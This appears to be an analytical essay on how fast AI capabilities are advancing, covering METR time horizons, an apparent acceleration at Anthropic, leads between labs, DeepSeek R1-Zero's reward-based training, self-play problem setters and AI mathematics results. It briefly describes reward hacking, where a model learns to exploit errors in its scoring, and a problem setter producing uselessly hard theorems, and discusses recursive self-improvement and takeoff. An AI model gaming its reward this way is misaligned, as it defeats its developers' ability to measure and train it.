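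A bigger objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work and are scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected, but one this large makes it risky to base forecasts about jobs on a horizon. Naam also argues that the horizon on real work grew more slowly from June to October than the charts imply. If so, the public measures overstate both the level and the speed of progress, and neither error would hide a jump.

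### Loss stopped telling the whole story

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve of pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a month after OpenAI published its own. Both curves fall, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, which can be large.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists some of Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4o and o1 also had nearly the same loss, and scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a score 12 points worse. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss perform equally well, but they were studying pretraining alone. Once reinforcement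 learning became a large part of training, someone watching only the loss would have missed the bend of 2024.

Kaplan also wrote that better methods, rather than more computing, have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Those frontier models took less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a weaker model from the year before. Kaplan says outside estimates for Claude have typically been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his point about methods because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

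His account makes the smooth trend harder to take for granted. Rivals can see a new data centre being built, and chips take years to order, but one laboratory can find a better training method without anyone outside knowing, which is the kind of local gain Yudkowsky expected. So far, though, algorithmic gains in language models have come steadily. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, is an example of a large gain. It beat a model with four times as many weights, for the same compute, because DeepMind trained a smaller network on much more text. Other developers could use the same method as soon as they read the paper.

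### A step or a bend in 2026?

The strongest candidate for a recent jump is Mythos, a line of larger Claude models that Anthropic first previewed in spring 2026. In November METR published the results of an investigation that drew on internal data from Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central finding is that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. "RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement.

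Little of the evidence for this is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and settled on both a substantial jump at Mythos and faster progress afterward, at 1.63 times the earlier slope.

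A one-time jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart over a few months. If the old pace was 14 points a year and the new one is 28, the faster trend is 7 points above the old one after six months. A single jump of 7 points followed by the old pace gives the same score at that point. A year later, the two paths differ by 14 points. Only models from late 2026 and 2027 can show which path is right, but either way the gain over the old trend equals months of progress at the old pace.

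A bend in the trend could still produce a very fast takeoff without any sudden jump. If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, AI would gain one extra year of progress every year. If it doubled again each year, to 2, 4 and then 8 times the old speed, AI would be 11 years ahead of the old trend after three years. The record of language models counts against a single leap, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

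### How far ahead is the leader?

Leads can be measured directly from Epoch AI's table of scores. The table below lists each record with the first model from another developer to match it. Scores are on the index, and the last row uses Epoch AI's November reports.

| Record | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 11.5 months |
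| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 4.1 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1.5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), roughly tied | November 2026 | About a week |

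GPT-4's lead of nearly a year resembles DeepMind's in Go. No later lead in the table lasted half as long, and the last one had gone by 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. Small differences shouldn't carry much weight, since each score has an error of two or three points. (Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after only two months.)

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail by some months. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, a level that o1 had passed a month earlier. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from Moonshot, scored 157.3, just over four months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level.

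This fits poorly with Tegmark's opening story, in which no other team comes close, and with Yudkowsky's expectation that one project would pull away. It is closer to what Christiano predicted for a field where many companies spend heavily. But release dates reflect only the models that companies choose to sell. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that laboratories have stronger models they haven't released and can run them with far more computing power than any customer. Similarly, nobody outside DeepMind could rate AlphaGo's unpublished versions.

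The same lead in months also amounts to more points on the index when progress speeds up. A three-month lead is 3.5 points at 14 points a year and 7 points at 28. Doubling the pace therefore brings the field somewhat closer to Tegmark's single winner.

### Forecasters fell behind a steady line

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast for a hard mathematics benchmark was also far off.

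The capabilities index shows no obvious jump in those months that would explain such a large surprise. In April 2025 o3 held the record at 147. Adding 14 points a year gives about 167 by the end of September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was at 169. Extending the pace from before 2024 would have given 156 to 159. The pace had increased shortly before the forecasts began, so extending the long-run average gave too low an estimate.

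Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in the discussions between Yudkowsky and Christiano and now works at METR, made a careful version of this mistake. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above it in case the recent pace was faster. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the model released two and a half months before it, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. That increase put Opus 4.6 about six months ahead of schedule by the seven-month doubling time, but less than three months ahead by a four-month doubling time. The lower end of METR's interval is consistent with almost no increase.

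Forecasts of a leap have also failed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, with a time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but that even much larger training runs had produced no very large jumps.

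### What Yudkowsky made of it

Yudkowsky changed part of his view in 2021, before GPT-4. He said he was unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required" before systems start to generalise, and by how quickly they improve with more compute. Like AlphaGo Zero's gains, these had come without recursive self-improvement, and he again counted them as evidence against Hanson's view.

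But he also conceded a point to gradualism about takeoff. If simply making systems bigger could take them to human level or beyond, he could imagine AI staying for a while at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" before any foom began. The following years matched this fairly well.

Some of his readers disputed his scoring. One wrote that deep learning contradicted both men, since intelligence turned out to need neither the secret ingredient Yudkowsky expected nor the accumulated specialist components Hanson expected. The same reader thought Yudkowsky's long-held view of the range of human intelligence had aged badly. In that view, the distance from a dull person to Einstein is tiny beside the distance from an animal to the dull person, so an AI should take a long time to reach ordinary human ability and then hardly any to pass the best humans. Another reader answered that AI had gone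 from below human to above it in a few years at chess, Go, Atari games and Diplomacy. But a short total time doesn't test the idea, which is about how much of that time comes before AI reaches ordinary human ability and how much comes after. AI Impacts estimates that chess and Go programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level. On many tasks, language models are still between those levels.

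Yudkowsky's present view is compatible with all of this. In notes he exchanged in 2021 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, he separated two claims. He was nearly sure of the first, that an AI well above the ability of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the last century, could improve itself to superintelligence. The second concerns how fast AI improves before that point, and he said his theory doesn't strongly constrain it. Long and fairly smooth progress through the human range therefore neither counts against the first claim nor confirms it.

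The two sides do differ on how self-improvement would start. Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor implies a threshold, while Christiano expected a slow start. METR estimates that the pace of AI research has roughly doubled since October 2025. This fits Christiano's view better, because the effect is modest and came before AI could do the research alone. The estimate covers about a year at one company.

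## Where has learning from trial and reward brought rapid gains since 2024?

The fastest gains have come in mathematics and programming puzzles, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Developers trained language models on these problems with a method close to AlphaGo Zero's, in which the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the model learns from the ones that worked. Researchers call such an automatic check a verifier. Examples include the rules of Go, a test suite for a program and a proof checker for a theorem.

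OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first well-known language model trained by trial and reward on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, o1 and its successors o3 and o4-mini were all built on GPT-4o. OpenAI published few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published many more in January 2025.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

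*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. Each training step goes like this:

1. Pick 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic that have checkable answers.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each. The prompt asks only for some reasoning followed by a final answer.
3. Score each attempt with simple rules. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against test cases. A smaller check rewards the right layout.
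4. Make the better attempts at each question more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Step 4 uses a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that question) / standard deviation of those rewards

If 2 of the 16 attempts are right, and counting only the reward for correctness, the average reward is 0.125 and the advantage is about +2.6 for a right attempt and −0.4 for a wrong one. Two other terms limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from a recent copy of itself.

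R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts at roughly 208,000 different questions. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which covers the first release, gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%. R1-Zero also did better than about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

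The attempts grew longer as training went on, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The score and the length of the answers also jumped at around step 8,200, because the team had just doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

### What it shares with AlphaGo Zero

R1-Zero had about as much practice as AlphaGo Zero, which played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Both learned from final results, and neither copied human solutions during that practice.

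However, AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, while R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. That text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

The advantage formula shows why R1-Zero needed this start. If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, they get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that answers correctly one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts. At one time in a thousand, the chance is under 2%. A network with random weights would write gibberish and practically never be right. In Go, even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so an untrained network can learn from its first games.

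AlphaGo Zero also learned more from each attempt, because its search gave it feedback on every move, while R1-Zero got one score for a whole answer. Self-play automatically supplied AlphaGo Zero with hard problems by matching it against an opponent of its own strength, whereas R1-Zero worked through a fixed list of questions. DeepSeek's team concluded that the key was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

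### Models that set their own problems

Researchers have tried to get the same effect in language models by having one model both set problems and solve them. The best-known system of this kind, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), uses problems about short Python programs. For a program that doubles every number in a list, the model might have to work out what the program returns for a given list, find a list that produces a given result, or write the program from examples. Python runs the code to check each answer.

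The problem-setter earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds:

setter's reward = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, otherwise 1 − success rate

It therefore does best with problems the solver can only just manage. This takes over the role of the evenly matched opponent in Go.

The system started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and a single example, a program that returns its input. Although it practised only on code puzzles, its average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, as well as from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. Its combined score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable system trained on human-written problems.

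The title overstates this a little, since the Qwen model had learned from human text. In mathematics alone, systems that practised on human-written problems still did better, and the best scored 45.8. With a different starting model, Llama 3.1, self-set problems added 3.2 points and human-written ones added 4.5.

Self-play of this kind tends to stall. Bailey, Wen and colleagues ran it for much longer than earlier studies had in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A problem setter rewarded only for difficulty learned to write problems that were hard in useless ways. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "this or that", and they kept getting longer.

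The remedy was to add a third role, a guide, which scores each new problem by how cleanly it is stated and how closely it relates to a target theorem that the solver hasn't proved yet. The setter's reward is its difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score. After 200 rounds with the guide, a 7-billion-weight model had solved more of about 3,300 target theorems than a 671-billion-weight model. The comparison favors the small model, which had up to 1,600 attempts at each theorem while the large one had four. But the method also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, by about 7% in the share of theorems the model would eventually solve.

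Later work in 2026 mostly tries to find better ways of choosing what to practise:

- *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a new problem if learning from it would change the solver in the same direction as learning from a set of reference problems. This beat Absolute Zero on both coding and mathematics. In Lean, the setter learned to copy the reference theorems it had seen. With a bonus for novelty, the system matched a baseline with 40% fewer GPU-hours.
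- *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system for software engineering in which one model alternates between planting bugs and fixing them.
- *SPADE* (2026) has models practise in generated environments that a computer can run. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) records the causes of recurring errors and writes new questions about them.
- *Explorer-Zero* (2026) takes on long tasks by dividing the reward into parts that can each be verified.

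Some systems learn without a true verifier. Agent0, described in *Learning What to Practice*, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. That works while the model is usually right, but an error that most attempts share will also count as correct. Similarly, KataGo's blind spot for rings survived millions of self-play games because every opponent shared it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) points out that most self-play work sticks to code and mathematics because verifiers exist there. It applies self-play to detecting false statements in AI output, which has no ready-made check. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) also aims to scale up without a verifier.

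### What the extra practice costs

Reinforcement learning at first cost much less than pretraining. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000 in chip rental, on top of about $5.6 million for the final training run of its base model. Even if R1-Zero's attempts had averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total 53 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number the base model was trained on.

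When reinforcement learning is a small part of a company's computing budget, the company can multiply it by ten or a hundred before the total changes much. This helps explain how progress could speed up around 2024 without a matching rise in total computing. Once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the total budget does.

Bailey and colleagues measured how the gain from more practice falls off. They fitted this curve to the share of theorems solved after C attempts:

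share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling that more practice approaches, C_mid is the amount of practice that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how quickly the rest of the gain follows. If B were 1, ten times C_mid would bring 91% of the possible gain, and a hundred times would bring 99%. The second tenfold increase would therefore take ten times as much practice as the first and add about a fifth as much gain.

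Below the ceiling, the curve resembles the one Jones found in Hex. If you convert the odds of solving a reachable theorem into Elo points, each tenfold increase in practice adds 400 × B points, compared with about 500 in Hex. The ceiling in Hex was perfect play, while in Lean it depended on the training method. Self-play with a guide was valuable because it raised this ceiling, A.

Larger models also gain more from the same kind of reinforcement learning. Absolute Zero models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning therefore increase each other's benefits, which makes it hard to say how much of either a given gain requires.

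### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AlphaZero's method will extend far beyond games. They expect a new generation of agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that the essay comes from a forthcoming MIT Press book.

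Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits what AI can learn. A model that imitates people can become competent at almost anything people write about, but it won't get far past what people already know. Human raters impose a similar limit, because they can't reward an idea whose value they don't recognise. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences in the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a system working on climate from carbon dioxide levels.

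Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. According to vollenweider-io's *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reported at about $1 billion.

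A proof checker returns a result in seconds, but most of the other proposed rewards take much longer to measure. Collecting 4.9 million nights of sleep feedback from one person, one for each of AlphaGo Zero's games, would take more than 13,000 years. A company with five million users could collect that much in one night, but these would all be first attempts made at the same time, whereas AlphaGo Zero could use what it learned from the first thousand games in the next thousand. Carbon dioxide would be even harder to use as a reward, because there is only one atmosphere and many things besides the agent's actions affect it.

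The essay makes a good case that learning from results can take AI past human knowledge, but it gives much less reason to expect this to happen as quickly as it did in Go.

### Mathematics as the closest match to Go

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Their score would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. One of the four was the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved.

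AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero more closely than R1-Zero does. It searches for a proof in Lean much as AlphaZero searches for a move, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training the system on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest Olympiad problems, the system also generated millions of variations of each problem and practised on them before trying the original again.

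People first had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and some of the solutions then took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours. AlphaProof also had limitations with other kinds of difficult problems (Nature Asia, 2025).

By the time AI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, researchers had harder tests. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 holds the hardest, at research level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, a figure that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Later that month the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, as henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reported. (Epoch AI had revised the problem set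 in between, so the two scores aren't from exactly the same test.)

AI had also begun to solve problems that no person had solved. AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, settled nine open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, according to engineer-news (2026). OpenAI announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026) reports that GPT-6 solved five open problems in a day.

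The most famous results came in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximate solutions computers can find efficiently. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November an AI proof settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, and AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The proof checker Lean has checked the main result of that disproof, and the Unique Games proof also has a Lean version.

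### A jump or a steep trend?

AI's progress in mathematics fits a steep trend better than a jump. A steady climb in ability can look abrupt in benchmark scores, as it can in match results. The Elo formula can correct for this if you treat each problem as an opponent. On this scale, going from 5% to 97.6% is a gain of about 1,150 points in 14 months. A model gaining the same number of points every month would have scored about 22% a quarter of the way through, 59% at the midpoint and 88% at three-quarters. We therefore can't tell from the first and last scores alone whether there was a jump.

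The results in between suggest that AI advanced in steps. It went from a silver medal in a school mathematics contest in July 2024 to gold in July 2025, then solved lesser-known open problems by mid-2026 and famous ones that autumn. AI took about 27 months to go from the level of excellent teenagers to solving problems that every mathematician who tried had failed to solve, about as long as Go programs took over their last stretch.

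GPT-6 Astra also wasn't far out of line with the models around it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 170 on the mathematics part of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 166 overall, two points above the previous leader. (Epoch AI later put its overall score at 169.) The four-point gap between Lee's two figures equals three to four months of progress at the index's recent pace.

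At least one result in mathematics looks like a large jump. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how fast the work grows when computers multiply larger tables of numbers, so lower is better. The schoolbook method gives 3. Researchers lowered it to about 2.376 by 1990 and to about 2.371 by 2024. The AI result lowered it to 2.25, with a proof that it can't go lower, as the computer scientist Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

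By AI Impacts' method, that step equals more than 800 years of progress at the pace since 1990. If the trend starts in 1969, when researchers first got the matrix multiplication exponent below 3, it is closer to nine years. So a smooth rise in AI's ability can produce a sudden change in a field that AI enters, for much the same reason that AlphaGo looked sudden to Go players. But people choose which successes to announce, and matrix multiplication is only one problem. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a fairer test for the future, which gives each AI system a fixed budget to prove or disprove 68 significant Erdős problems. The problems were open in August 2026, chosen beforehand and written in Lean.

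### Work that is harder to check

DeepSeek trained R1 with both strong and weak verifiers. For general helpfulness, it used a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Mixed training that included this reward raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to everyday requests, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME score barely changed.

So a weak verifier can bring large gains, but it becomes less useful as training continues. The team used the preference reward for only the last 400 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring. R1-Zero's rule-based rewards had kept working for 10,400 steps. For tasks with no reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on human-written examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

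Test suites are a fairly good way to verify software, but running them on a large program takes a long time. DeepSeek therefore did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and R1 improved only modestly on its predecessor there. By September 2026 AI had made great progress in software, but GPT-6 Astra still scored 164 on that part of Epoch AI's index, six points below its mathematics score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software, so some of the gap reflects what each company chose to train for.

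Real research work is even messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. From August to mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

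The last figure counts only such coding tasks as agents finished unaided, so the other 75% includes tasks they completed after a person stepped in. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, simplifies this to agents failing at 75% of the tasks.

Expressing each gain in Elo points per month allows a rough comparison with Go:

| Task | Period | Change | Elo points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
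| Go, from the Fan Hui version to Master | October 2015 – January 2017 | 3,144 to 4,858 | 114 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 – September 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 83 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | March – October 2026 | 13% to 35% | 32 |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | March – October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 26 |

Performance in mathematics improved at about three-quarters of AlphaGo's pace, and performance on OpenAI's research tasks at about a quarter. These figures are rough because scores rise more slowly for the same improvement when tasks vary widely in difficulty, and the FrontierMath starting point is based on a few solved problems. OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assigned harder work as the agents got better, the table understates the improvement.

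### How well does the rule hold?

These cases suggest that AI progresses as fast as it did in Go when a computer can check the answers and each attempt takes little time and computing. This is close to Karpathy's conditions for a task that an AI can practise. Mathematics meets both conditions and came closest to Go's pace. At least in DeepSeek's training, reinforcement learning brought slower gains in large software projects, where each attempt takes more time and computing, and in writing, which is harder for a computer to check.

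OpenAI's two extreme figures fit the rule badly. Code that serves models has tests and measurable speed, while watching a training run for trouble has no obvious verifier, yet the agents did far better at watching training runs. The likely reason is that this task is easier. A success rate at one moment reflects both how hard a task is and how fast AI is improving at it, and the rule concerns only the speed of improvement. OpenAI would have to publish the same two figures for several dates before they could be evidence for or against the rule.

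The rule also needs a third condition, that the model sometimes succeeds at the start. A proof checker does not help a system that never finds a proof. Pretraining on human text has met this condition for language models, and the problem setters in self-play are meant to maintain it by offering problems just within the solver's reach.

Models also improve at tasks they haven't practised, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. Training on code puzzles raised the Absolute Zero model's mathematics score by 15 points. R1-Zero, trained on mathematics, code and logic, scored 75.8% on a test of graduate-level science questions. If enough of what models learn from checkable work carries over, they will also improve faster at work that can't be checked. So far, skills have carried over unevenly. In one stage of R1's training, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised its AIME score from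 59% to 74%, but its AlpacaEval score only from 50 to 56.
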